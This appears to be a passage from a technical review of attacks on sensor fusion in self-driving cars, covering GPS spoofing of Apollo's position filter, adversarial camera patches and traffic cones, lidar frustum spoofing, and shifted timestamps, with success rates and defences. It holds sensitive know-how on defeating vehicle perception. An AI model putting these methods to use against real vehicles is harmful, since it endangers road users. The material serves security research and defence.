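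The fused interval can also be wider than that of any sound sensor. If the lidar reports [28, 30], the radar [30, 34] and a corrupted camera [20, 40], the fused interval is [28, 34]. Marzullo shows that having more than $3f$ sensors prevents this when a corrupted sensor can report an interval of any width. Preventing it with one corrupted sensor therefore takes at least four sensors in total. His paper is about failures, but the guarantee also covers deliberate attacks because a failed sensor may report anything.

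Ivanov, Pajic and Lee adapted the method to an attacker who wants to widen the fused interval without being caught. When sensors share a communication bus, a corrupted sensor that transmits late can read the others' intervals first and choose its own to match, as the camera did above. They recommend that sensors transmit in order from most to least precise. They also use the system's known motion to carry earlier measurements forward, which can narrow the fused interval.

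### When a fused position follows the false signal

Most working systems use neither of these methods. The usual choice for estimating a vehicle's position is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. The position estimators in self-driving cars show what can happen when such a filter treats false data as ordinary noise. (They tell a car where it is on its map and don't detect objects.)

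For a single coordinate, the filter turns its estimate $\hat{x}$ and a measurement $z$ into a new estimate:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K\,(z - \hat{x}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the variance of the filter's estimation error and $R$ is the variance of the measurement error, so a filter with a large $P$ follows new measurements closely. Many filters also reject a measurement as an outlier if $(z-\hat{x})^2/(P+R)$ exceeds a threshold, typically 3.841.

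Both safeguards weaken when the filter's estimate is uncertain. Suppose the measurement variance is 1. If the estimate's variance $P$ is 1/9, the largest deviation that passes the test is about 2.07, and the filter moves its estimate by a tenth of that, or 0.21. If $P$ is 1, a deviation of 2.77 passes and the filter moves its estimate by half of that, or 1.39, so a single false measurement can shift the estimate almost seven times as far.

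False data from one sensor can be enough to defeat a fused estimate. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on the position estimator of Baidu's Apollo, the driving software behind a self-driving taxi service in China. The estimator combines satellite positioning, a lidar system that matches scans against a map, and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The attack falsified only the satellite positions. Before 2020, there were reasons to think fusion would withstand such an attack. A survey, *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), notes that false signals in one sensor often aren't enough, and describes an attack on an inclination estimate that needed to target all three of the sensors used.

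They first searched for the most damaging false positions over ten-second windows. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 8 cm, because the lidar kept correcting it. On a recording of a real drive, the error in most windows was also too small to put the car off the road, which is fair evidence that fusion helps. But in 14% of the windows, the error exceeded 2 m.

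In those windows the error grew exponentially. The filter's uncertainty was relatively high, mostly because of noise and inaccuracy in the lidar matching, so it gave the satellite positions a large weight. As the estimate moved away from the true position, it differed more from the correct lidar measurements, until the outlier test rejected them. From then on nothing corrected the error. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

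An attacker can't see when the filter is uncertain, so the FusionRipper attack has two stages. The attacker first sends modestly false positions and watches how the vehicle responds, then increases the falsification once the response suggests a vulnerable period. The attack was tested on six recordings of real drives, starting from every possible moment in each. When it could last two minutes, the best settings for each recording moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough to put it in the opposite lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. On the one recording used to test the stages separately, either stage alone succeeded at most 14% of the time.

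These rates assume that the attacker already knows the best settings for the drive. With settings chosen from other recordings, success rates fell only to 84% and 81%. A bigger limitation is that Shen and colleagues did not attack a real vehicle, citing cost and legal restrictions. When they included Apollo's steering control, the attack still succeeded in 97% and 94% of attempts on one recording, and the simulated car hit a barrier or a stop sign.

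The theory above helps explain the result. If the inertial data are trustworthy, Apollo has two independent sources of absolute position. That is enough to detect one false source but not to correct for it, because the position is unobservable once both sources are removed. The filter's outlier test doesn't achieve even this detection, because it compares each measurement with an estimate that the attacker has already influenced.

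Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the position with camera-based lane detection as a possible defence. They add that even perfect detection of attacks would leave the car without a reliable position, and it might stop in the middle of a motorway, so they would prefer a method that corrects the error. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a sophisticated attacker can evade fusion filters by keeping the false track consistent with the vehicle's actual motion and with the road network.

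### Why the guarantees don't carry over to object detection

Position estimation is close to the textbook problem because it has a fixed list of unknowns, well-understood equations of motion, and sensors that measure the same few quantities. Object detection lacks most of these features.

The first thing perception lacks is a known linear model. No simple matrix turns a list of cars and pedestrians into camera pixels or lidar points, and the number of objects isn't known in advance. The equations of motion can predict where a car will be in the next frame, but they are little help in determining whether a newly reported car exists. Researchers have extended the theory to some nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) defines sparse observability for them, but still assumes that the functions describing the system's evolution and its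 sensors are known. In *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020) prove only a sufficient condition, which requires estimators that already tolerate attack signals to some degree. A neural network does not have this property by default, though a later section describes certified bounds for limited changes to its input.

The second problem is that the measurements must be comparable. Marzullo's intervals must all refer to the same physical quantity at the same time. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) likewise averages readings within groups of sensors, which makes sense only if the sensors measure the same thing. A late-fusion system can partly meet this requirement by comparing the distances of the boxes it has paired. But if the camera reports nothing, whether because the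 object is hidden from view, because it is too far away, or because an attacker has removed it, there is no interval to compare. Even when a detector reports a distance, it doesn't give a guaranteed range around it, and the average errors in the nuScenes comparison don't limit its error in a particular case.

Deep fusion makes the comparison harder still, because neither sensor produces an estimate of its own.

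The last assumption is a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) considers vehicles that share measurements, and justifies such a limit by assuming that few vehicles have faulty sensors at once or that the attacker's capabilities are limited. A single car with camera, lidar and radar can tolerate at most one corrupted modality, and only if each modality can establish the relevant facts alone. That condition is doubtful because radar has trouble with parked cars. Adding five more cameras doesn't raise the limit if the same printed pattern deceives all six.

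The algorithms assume this limit holds and can't check it. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example also corrupts the radar, which now reports [46, 58] m. Two of the three intervals then overlap on [46, 58], so Marzullo's method returns that as the distance to a car that is really 29 m away. It also flags the lidar, the only sensor that is still accurate, as faulty.

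## Can an altered camera image alone defeat a camera–lidar detector?

None of those guarantees covers a deep fusion network, so only experiments can show what one corrupted sensor does to it. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) altered the camera images of six camera–lidar detectors and left the lidar data clean. A pattern on a car lowered all six detectors' average confidence in that car by more than two thirds, and a pattern on the road badly degraded two of the six across a whole scene.

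### Why attack the sensor that matters less?

A printed pattern is enough to change a camera image. Earlier attacks on fusion had altered the lidar data, which took lasers and light sensors or precisely manufactured 3D objects. Cheng and colleagues chose the camera because it is cheaper to attack, even though these detectors get most of their accuracy from lidar. Their comparison of published mAP scores makes the camera look like the wrong target:

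| Detector | Cameras only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 |
| TransFusion | – | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| DeepInteraction | – | 0.692 | 0.699 |

BEVFusion-MIT is the system described in the first section, and BEVFusion-PKU is a different system with the same name. Adding cameras to lidar raises DeepInteraction's score by less than one point. Cheng and colleagues also found that replacing random pixels with noise reduced fusion detectors' accuracy much less than moving random lidar points did.

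Both comparisons measure how much the camera helps on average, but an attacker cares about the most harm the camera can do. A detector that gains almost nothing from its cameras may still have learned weights that let a strange image lower a confidence score. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) finds that BEVFusion stays robust to a partly covered camera as long as its lidar works. That robustness may not extend to attacks, because an attacker's pattern adds false information rather than just removing information as a covered lens does.

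### How a false image feature outweighs clean lidar

Cheng and colleagues explain the mechanism with a fusion network cut down to a single layer. It receives two image features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and three lidar features, $b_1$ to $b_3$, and computes each fused feature as a weighted sum:

$$c_i = w_{i1}a_1 + w_{i2}a_2 + w_{i3}b_1 + w_{i4}b_2 + w_{i5}b_3$$

If a pattern in the image changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, every fused feature $c_i$ changes by $w_{i1}\Delta$. The lidar terms stay the same, but they are only added to the camera terms, so they don't offset this change.

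Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fused feature supports the detection of a car when it is at least 2, and that the camera normally contributes 1 and the lidar 3. If the camera is blocked and contributes 0, the total is still 3 and the network detects the car. If an attacker drives the camera's contribution down to −2, the total falls to 1 and the network misses the car, even though the lidar data is unaltered. This can happen because the layer has no rule that keeps an object whenever the lidar supports it.

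This shows that the attack is possible, but its strength depends on the weights and on which image features reach the fused layer. If the network discarded $a_1$ before fusion, changing $a_1$ would do nothing. A real network also has many nonlinear layers, so an attacker can't set the camera's contribution directly and has to search for a pattern that produces the desired value.

The same contamination can happen in early fusion. PointAugmenting, one of the six detectors, attaches image features to the lidar points before the main network processes them, so genuine points can carry false features. Cheng and colleagues did not test late fusion. In that design, a camera patch would corrupt only the camera's detections, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the system gives those detections.

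### Mapping the sensitive parts of the image

An ordinary adversarial patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects but left DeepInteraction's detections intact. Cheng and colleagues therefore begin by finding out which parts of the image a given detector is sensitive to. Optimising a separate patch for every region would take far too long, so they optimise a pattern $p$ and a mask $M$ over the whole image at once:

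$$\min_{p,\,M}\; \text{MSE}\big(s(x',\, x_L),\, 0\big) + \lambda\, \text{MSE}(M,\, 0), \qquad x' = x_C \odot (1-M) + p \odot M$$

$s$ gives the confidence scores of the detected objects, MSE is the mean squared error, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the original image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The first term pushes the scores towards zero, which is easiest if the pattern covers everything. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises coverage. The optimised mask therefore has high values only where changing the image lowers the scores most, and this mask is the sensitivity map.

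The sensitivity map is designed to reveal where a pattern could lower a pedestrian's score, even if that place is on the road. The better-known heatmaps instead show which parts of an image a network relied on for its output, so they would highlight the pedestrian and mostly leave out the road.

A detector is **object-sensitive** if the mask is, on average, more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and **globally sensitive** otherwise. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting were object-sensitive, as was BEVFormer, a camera-only detector included for comparison. Both BEVFusion systems were globally sensitive. To check this, Cheng and colleagues placed separate test patches on the road and on pedestrians. As expected from the maps, the road patch affected only BEVFusion-PKU, while the pedestrian patch affected both BEVFusion-PKU and DeepInteraction.

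### One patch for the scene, another for a single object

The map determines which patches the attacker can use in the second stage. Against a globally sensitive detector, the attacker can place a scene-wide patch on a fixed surface such as the road, optimised to lower the scores of all objects around a stationary vehicle. An object-centred patch, which goes on the target itself and lowers only the target's score, works on both types of detector.

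Both attacks are white-box. While optimising the pattern, the software projects it into each training image as the camera would see it and varies its colours to imitate different lighting. An older method, built to attack networks that estimate depth from a single image, searches for the position and the pattern together. It fooled these detectors on single images, but its patches spread across both moving objects and background, so nobody could have put one up in a street. The two-stage method took about 12 hours on one graphics card to classify a detector and about three more to produce a patch.

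| Detector | mAP: clean | mAP: scene-wide patch | Target score: clean | Target score: object-centred patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
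| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

In the abstract of *Fusion Is Not Enough*, mAP falls from 0.824 to 0.353 and the target score falls from 0.728 to 0.156. The mAP figures are for BEVFusion-PKU alone, the worst case, while the target scores are averages over the six fusion detectors.

The scene-wide patch had almost no effect on the four object-sensitive fusion detectors. On the two BEVFusion systems, pedestrian detection was among the worst affected, and that result matters more for safety than the overall mAP. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242 on BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.989 to 0.337 on BEVFusion-MIT. For barriers it fell less, from about 0.90 to just over 0.6 on both systems.

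The object-centred results are worse for fusion. Every detector's average confidence score for the target car fell below 0.3, the study's minimum for a valid detection, although an average doesn't show how many frames the car was missed in. Detection of other objects hardly changed. The score for the target fell by 90% in the camera-only detector and by an average of 79% in the fusion detectors, with TransFusion at 89%. The fusion detectors had correct lidar data on the car throughout, but it made surprisingly little difference.

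These figures come from a very small sample of driving. Cheng and colleagues tested the scene-wide patch on one recording of a car waiting at a traffic light, using the first 245 frames to optimise the patch and the next 245 to test it. The two halves show different traffic at the same junction. The object-centred test used another recording in the same way, with one car driving ahead. Each mAP value also covers only one recording, which is probably why the values are so much higher than the published scores in the earlier table. The results show that the attack can work, but not how often it would work at other junctions or on other cars.

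### Why a pattern on the road affects distant objects

The most likely explanation for the two types of sensitivity is the image backbone, the network that extracts features from the camera image. Both BEVFusion systems use a Swin Transformer, while TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use a ResNet.

A ResNet computes each feature from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, usually 3 by 3 positions, so its features depend mostly on what is nearby. A Swin Transformer uses self-attention, which combines information from a much wider area. A pattern on the road can therefore change the features at a pedestrian's position. BEVFusion places those features in the pedestrian's squares of the top-down grid, alongside the clean lidar features.

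The detectors differ in other ways too, so Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet-50 in place of the Swin Transformer. The sensitive regions became more concentrated on objects. This is better evidence than a comparison of the original models because only the backbone changed, but they compared only the sensitivity maps and did not report attacking the retrained detector with a patch.

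Their proposed defence is to use a ResNet backbone. This should help against scene-wide patches, but it doesn't stop the object-centred attack. That attack cut the target's score by 79 to 89% in the three fusion detectors that they list as using a ResNet, and by 69 and 76% in the two that use a Swin Transformer. Changing the backbone might even make the object-centred attack slightly more effective, though five detectors that differ in many other respects are weak evidence for that.

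Detectors with ResNet backbones can also be fooled without altering the target itself. *SABER* (2025) describes an attack on three such camera-only detectors that places a specially shaped and coloured object beside a vehicle without touching it. With realistic occlusion, the detectors found about 25 to 45% fewer of the target vehicles than when a plain grey object stood in the same place. The object is close to the vehicle in the image, so this result is consistent with the idea that a ResNet responds mainly to nearby parts of the image. Unaltered lidar data might have reduced the effect, but the experiments didn't include a fusion detector.

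Cheng and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers could better protect their models from leaks, since the attack needs full knowledge of the detector. That would make the attack harder to prepare but would not make the detector more robust. They also mention alarms for disagreement between the camera and the lidar, but with only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Printed patches and simulated streets

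For the physical test, three volunteers stood on a closed road in roughly the same positions as pedestrians in a nuScenes recording. Cheng and colleagues used a phone to photograph them with and without a printed scene-wide patch, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with these photos. The other camera views and all the lidar data came from the original recording.

BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the pedestrians was 0.673 on the original images and 0.672 on the new photos without the patch, so swapping the images had almost no effect by itself. With the patch, the score fell to 0.217. In a morning repeat of the evening test, the patch lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.253, so the attack still worked with a printed patch and in different light.

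This experiment tests only the camera half of the attack, because the lidar data was recorded on a different day, with different people and without the printed sheet. A flat sheet on the road may not change the lidar data much, but this set-up can't confirm that.

In the simulated test, the open driving simulator CARLA generated matching camera and lidar data for a vehicle arriving at a junction. At simulated noon, BEVFusion-PKU's average precision on pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184. Across four times of day, the reduction ranged from 53% to 66%. The patch was produced using different pedestrians, so it was not tailored to the ones in the test.

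The pattern has to cover enough pixels to work, so distance is a serious limit. In a further test on nuScenes data, the scene-wide patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59 to 71% at the five shortest distances tried, but by only 9% at the next and 0.3% at the longest. Patch size also mattered for the object-centred attack. In simulation, at the longest distance tried, the largest patch lowered DeepInteraction's score for the target by 78%, while the smallest lowered it by 4%.

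A moving car might therefore detect a pedestrian from further away, before a road patch takes effect, and its tracking software might retain that detection. Cheng and colleagues expect the missed detections to disrupt tracking too, and add that a failure at short range leaves less time to react. They didn't test either point on a complete driving system. The more plausible danger is that a car stopped at a junction or behind another vehicle pulls away without detecting what is in front of it.

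### A coloured traffic cone in 2026

Cui, Tan and colleagues (*AdvMTO*, 2026) attacked DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-MIT again, along with the camera-only BEVFormer. They digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours separately for each detector. In the colour-only version, the lidar data showed an ordinary cone. They tested each set of colours on 86 scenes not used in the optimisation, a much broader test than one junction. The test covered only positions where all three detectors recognised the unaltered cone.

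DeepInteraction's average confidence in the cone fell from 0.543 to 0.028, and its confidence was below the detection threshold of 0.3 in every position. BEVFusion's average fell only from 0.443 to 0.368, and its confidence dropped below the threshold in 23% of positions. Random colours that altered the image to a similar degree lowered neither detector's score, so the optimised pattern caused the drops, not just the cone's unusual appearance.

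BEVFormer's confidence fell from 0.793 to 0.103 under a much tighter limit on colour changes than the fusion detectors had. With the same tight limit for all three, the reductions were 87% for BEVFormer, 76% for DeepInteraction and 15% for BEVFusion. Clean lidar data thus went with far more protection in one fusion detector than in the other. (BEVFusion did much worse when Cui and colleagues also altered the cone's shape, which changes the lidar data. A later section discusses such objects.)

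BEVFusion's result looks much better than in the earlier study, where an object-centred patch reduced its confidence in a car by 69%. The later attack, however, had to work across many scenes, had a different kind of target, and included penalties that kept the colours close to those of a normal cone. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so it should not be read as progress.

These results also don't show whether newer detectors resist camera attacks better, because DeepInteraction and BEVFusion both date from 2022. For camera–radar fusion, Zhou and colleagues tested five algorithms against altered camera images and altered radar data, and found a clear asymmetry in their robustness.

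## Can false lidar returns or shifted timestamps alone defeat a fusion detector?

The camera–lidar detectors in the last section get most of their accuracy from lidar, so false lidar data should damage them more than a false image. How well several fusion detectors resisted false lidar points depended on where the points were. They resisted very well when attackers placed the points without regard to the camera image, but failed when the points lay in the same direction as a real car. Other detectors failed when the lidar data were genuine but slightly out of date.

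### One direction, two distances

A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to come back. An attacker who detects the pulses and sends back similar light at a chosen moment can make the lidar record points where there is nothing. The equipment in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could reliably add as many as 200 points. A real car 25 m away may return only a couple of hundred, though an average KITTI scan contains 120,000.

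In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) call an attack that adds false lidar points naive if it ignores the camera. If the image shows an empty road where the false points are, the sensors disagree. Frustum PointNet, the cascaded detector described in the first section, does not examine these points because its image detector has found no object in that direction.

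Their alternative is the **frustum attack**, which puts the false points in the frustum of a real car. It works because a single camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance. With the 700-pixel focal length used earlier, a point on a car 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right appears 70 pixels right of the image centre. A false point 30 m ahead and 3 m to the right appears at the same place, since 700 × 3 / 30 is also 70. The software therefore projects the false point onto the real car in the image, so the clean camera data support the false object.

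Apparent size offers some protection. A car 1.8 m wide covers 63 pixels at 20 m, and would have to be 2.7 m wide to cover as many at 30 m. A detector that strictly checked width against distance could reject the false position. But vehicles differ in width, and if the false position were 22 m, the car would only have to be 2 m wide.

The camera and the lidar therefore both indicate an object's direction and type, but the system depends almost entirely on the lidar for the object's distance. As the section on guarantees showed, a system can detect one corrupted sensor only if the others can determine the same quantity without it. Radar would provide a second distance measurement, but Hallyburton and colleagues tested only camera and lidar.

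### How the detectors fared

The study tested three lidar-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) and five fusion systems: Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet (cascaded fusion), AVOD and EPNet (deep fusion), and Baidu's Apollo (late fusion). Apollo was tested only in a simulated drive. The success rates come from the other seven systems, which processed KITTI recordings with false points added in software.

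The naive attack often fooled all three lidar-only detectors at close range. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against the fusion detectors Frustum PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD. EPNet, another fusion detector, was fooled more often, probably because it is prone to false detections. Nearly 40% of the objects it reported in unaltered KITTI data weren't there. The results for the first three fusion detectors are good evidence that fusion can stop an attack on one sensor, provided the attacker ignores the other.

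Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack on every car that a detector had found in the KITTI validation data. They tried many combinations of point count and distance on each car, about 11 million attempts per detector. A car counted as "attackable" if at least one combination created a false object. Nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 m away were attackable for each of the seven detectors. Hiding the real car was harder, but for every detector except EPNet, half of the cars at 35 m could be hidden by at least one combination.

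"Attackable" is a generous measure, because a car counts if any one of many attempts works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 combinations each work 15% of the time, independently of each other. At least one will work on 96% of cars, but an attacker who has to choose one in advance will succeed only 15% of the time. The measured success rates for single combinations varied a lot. The attack failed when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two. It generally worked better on cars further away.

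However, the attack needed few points and little precision. The minimum number of points needed averaged less than 20 for nearly all the detectors, and a random cluster worked about as well as points in the shape of a car. In one example, Frustum PointNet received 238 genuine points from a car 25 m away and 20 false points behind it, and it reported a car at the false position. Because it reports only one object per frustum, it missed the real car. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation because the car appears to have moved.

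(The name can mislead. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) uses "frustum" for lidar-only attacks that hide an object by disturbing all the points in its frustum, which takes so much spoofing that the hardware can overheat.)

Existing defences against lidar spoofing didn't help much. One of them, CARLO, rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. At least 92% of successful frustum attacks still worked with CARLO in place, whichever detector it protected. These tests only used false points behind a real car, which blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise cross that space, so a false object there looks solid. CARLO might do better against false points in front of the car, because pulses would have to cross the false object to reach the real one.

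Another defence, ShadowCatcher, examines the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. It stopped 42% of the attacks on Frustum PointNet, its best result with a fusion detector, but it also rejected 97% of the real objects. CARLO even enabled a new attack, in which random false points behind a real car made CARLO discard the car more than 40% of the time at 50 m.

### From single frames to a moving car

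A false object that appears in one frame may have no effect, because tracking software combines detections over time and ignores those that don't fit. Hallyburton and colleagues tested a tracker that used a Kalman filter with an outlier test, like the position estimator in the section on guarantees. They fed it detections from Frustum PointNet while moving the false points slightly between frames.

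In the first scene, a car stood 35 m away across a junction. The attack inserted ten clusters of points over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight of them. The tracker then predicted that a car would hit the victim in just over a second. In the second scene, the victim was following another car at the same speed on a motorway. Five false clusters in one second changed a reliable track of that car into one that showed it accelerating away, so adaptive cruise control might have sped up towards the car.

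The two scenes were hand-picked, and the tracker followed one object per frustum. This makes the attack easier, because the real car can't keep a separate track once the false object has replaced it.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested Apollo in stages, as far as the vehicle's controls. They recorded camera and lidar data in a driving simulator, added false lidar points in front of a real car, and ran Apollo on the altered data. Apollo detected a false object nearby and braked hard for it, even though its image detector recognised the real car throughout. The simulator then replayed Apollo's commands. The researchers couldn't properly test false points behind the car, because Apollo made hardly any evasive manoeuvres even when a real car drove straight at it.

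The attacker needs only a clear line of sight to the lidar and the approximate position of another vehicle, not knowledge of the detection software or access to the car's computers. In a physical test, a laser device moved false points towards and away from a target car within its frustum, but the device and the victim's lidar were both stationary. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that aiming at a moving victim remains difficult and that spoofing from outside the sensor takes precise aim, exact timing and continuous interaction with the lidar. The physical test therefore supports the claim that an attacker can place the points, but the evidence for effects on detection and driving comes from recordings and simulation.

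### Hiding a car with points above its roof

The frustum attack needs no knowledge of the network, but it hides real cars much less reliably than it creates false ones. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that aims only to hide cars and assumes full knowledge of the detector. It adds false lidar points above a car's roof and leaves the image unchanged. The attack targets MVX-Net, which projects each lidar point into the image and attaches to the point the image features at that location.

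MVX-Net attaches image features to lidar points, so a false point above the roof also brings in genuine image features from a place where there is no car. This weakens one reason to expect MVX-Net to resist lidar-only attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) suggests that fusion networks may be more robust to such attacks because they use image features directly.

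The attack software adjusts the false points to make the following sum as low as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{b} \text{IoU}(b^*, b)\,\log c_b$$

Here $b^*$ is the true box around the car, $b$ is a box that the network proposes, and $c_b$ is the network's confidence in that box. IoU measures the overlap between the two boxes, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Lowering the confidence in a box reduces the sum more when the box fits the car well, so the search concentrates on the boxes most likely to represent the real car. The false points also had to stay within the limits of a real lidar, which records at most one point per laser ray in the mode that Yang and colleagues assumed.

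In a test on 100 randomly chosen cars from KITTI, the attack hid 39% of the cars with 20 false points and 99% with 200. Gains were smaller beyond 100 points. In a second test, with 1,016 cars at distances of 5 to 45 m, distant cars were easier to hide. A nearby car returns more genuine points, and the network is more confident about it. In a third test, with 950 cars, the attack worked best on cars straight ahead, which the vehicle is most likely to hit.

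The 99% success rate requires an attacker who can add as many points as the 2020 equipment reliably could, has the network's parameters and can see its output. More importantly, the software optimised the points separately for each recorded scan, trying until the car disappeared or attempts ran out. On a road, the attacker would have to predict what the lidar is about to record and place the points accurately. Yang and colleagues tested none of this physically, so 99% is closer to an upper limit than to an expected success rate.

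*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, says that many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature. This makes it harder for attackers to add false points in a chosen pattern, but the survey also describes an attack that removes genuine points and doesn't need to be synchronised with the lidar.

An attacker can remove a real object's lidar points instead of adding false ones. Cao and Bhupathiraju (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used laser spoofing to make a lidar discard the genuine returns from an obstacle before they reached any detector. They evaluated the effect on Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD and a late-fusion system. The attack doesn't affect the camera's view of the obstacle, but a system that takes its distances from lidar may be unable to locate it.

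### Genuine data with the wrong time

All these attacks falsify what the lidar measures. An attacker can instead make the car combine an image and a scan from different moments, without altering either. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack DejaVu.

Each sensor's data carry a timestamp, which the fusion software uses to pair images with scans. Under DejaVu, the data arriving with timestamp $t$ actually date from an earlier time:

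$$t_{\text{actual}} = t - \delta$$

Suppose an oncoming car is 30 m away and approaching at 20 m/s. A lidar scan that is 0.1 seconds old puts the car at 32 m, while the current camera image shows it at 30 m. Ordinary delays are less of a problem because software that knows how old the data are can correct each object's position, but a shifted timestamp gives it the wrong age.

To shift timestamps, an attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, which is much more than the laser attacks require. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get in physically during maintenance, remotely through the entertainment or update system, or through a component tampered with during manufacture. The attacker can then disturb the sensors' shared clock or falsify the timestamps. Encrypting the sensor data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to read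 or change its content.

Shahriar and colleagues delayed recorded data by one to five frames and measured how accurately two detectors still located objects. A delay of a single frame had the following effect on average precision for cars:

| Detector and dataset | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, KITTI | 0.841 | almost unchanged | 0.097 | about the same as lidar late |
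| BEVFusion, nuScenes | 0.888 | about 0.82 | 0.305 | 0.096 |

Pedestrian detection degraded less, with average precision falling from 0.876 to 0.342 on MVX-Net and from 0.881 to 0.572 on BEVFusion. KITTI has ten frames a second, so the delay for MVX-Net was 0.1 seconds. It may have been longer for BEVFusion, since nuScenes has only two annotated frames a second.

Both detectors clearly depend on lidar for an object's position, but the mismatch between the sensors may not cause most of the damage. BEVFusion's accuracy is lowest when both streams are one frame late, even though the image and the scan then match perfectly, because everything it detects is out of date. With only the lidar late, its accuracy is three times as high, which suggests that the current images partly compensate for the old scan.

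An outdated box also lowers the score much as a missed car does. KITTI's 3D test for cars normally requires an overlap of 70%, and a box around a 4 m long car fails once it is more than 0.7 m too far forward or back. A car with a relative speed of just over 25 km/h moves that far in 0.1 seconds. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, a five-frame delay shifted many boxes towards the objects' past positions and made some objects disappear entirely. A fall of 88.5% in average precision therefore doesn't mean that 88.5% of the cars went undetected, although a car detected 2 m from its true position is still dangerous.

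Tracking gave the opposite result. Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, a camera-lidar system that detects cars in the KITTI dataset and follows them from frame to frame. A three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%, on a score that penalizes missed cars, false detections and confused identities. They suggest that tracking relies on the camera because image texture helps tell one car from another and the task doesn't need an exact 3D box. That is plausible, but they tested only one tracker on one dataset, so the result may not hold for tracking in general.

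Delaying both of MMF-JDT's streams by five frames lowered the score by only 1.4%, whereas random delays of up to five frames in each stream lowered it by 60.5%. So this tracker was harmed mainly by data that was out of order or out of sync, and old data did little harm as long as the streams matched.

Shahriar and colleagues also built a small test network from automotive Ethernet equipment, which replayed recorded sensor data outside a car. Falsified timestamps made the fusion software pair images with the wrong lidar scans. In a separate simulation using the driving software Autoware, delayed lidar data caused the vehicle to hit a kerb. This crash isn't evidence about fusion detectors, because it resulted from an error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and the software detected objects mainly by lidar.

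### Detecting the delay from the content

Checking timestamps doesn't help if the attacker controls them, so Shahriar and colleagues propose AION, a detector that compares the content of the camera and lidar streams. They train a network to turn each image and each lidar scan into a list of 256 numbers, so that the lists are similar if the data come from the same moment and different otherwise.

AION compares each of the last five images with each of the last five scans. It then looks for the sequence of pairings with the highest total similarity, a technique called dynamic time warping. If the streams are in step, the best sequence pairs the first image with the first scan, the second with the second, and so on. Each of these pairs should have a similarity near 1, so the total $\phi$ is close to the window length $w$, which is 5. The anomaly score is the shortfall:

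$$a = w - \phi$$

A high AION score suggests that one stream is late. On recorded data with artificial delays, the area under AION's detection curve was 0.94 to 0.97 for nuScenes and 0.92 to 0.98 for KITTI. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These are strong results, but they don't include AION's false alarm rate at a usable setting. At ten windows a second, a 1% false alarm rate would produce six false alarms a minute. The tests also used only constant and random delays, and an attacker who knew about AION might choose delays that are harder to detect.

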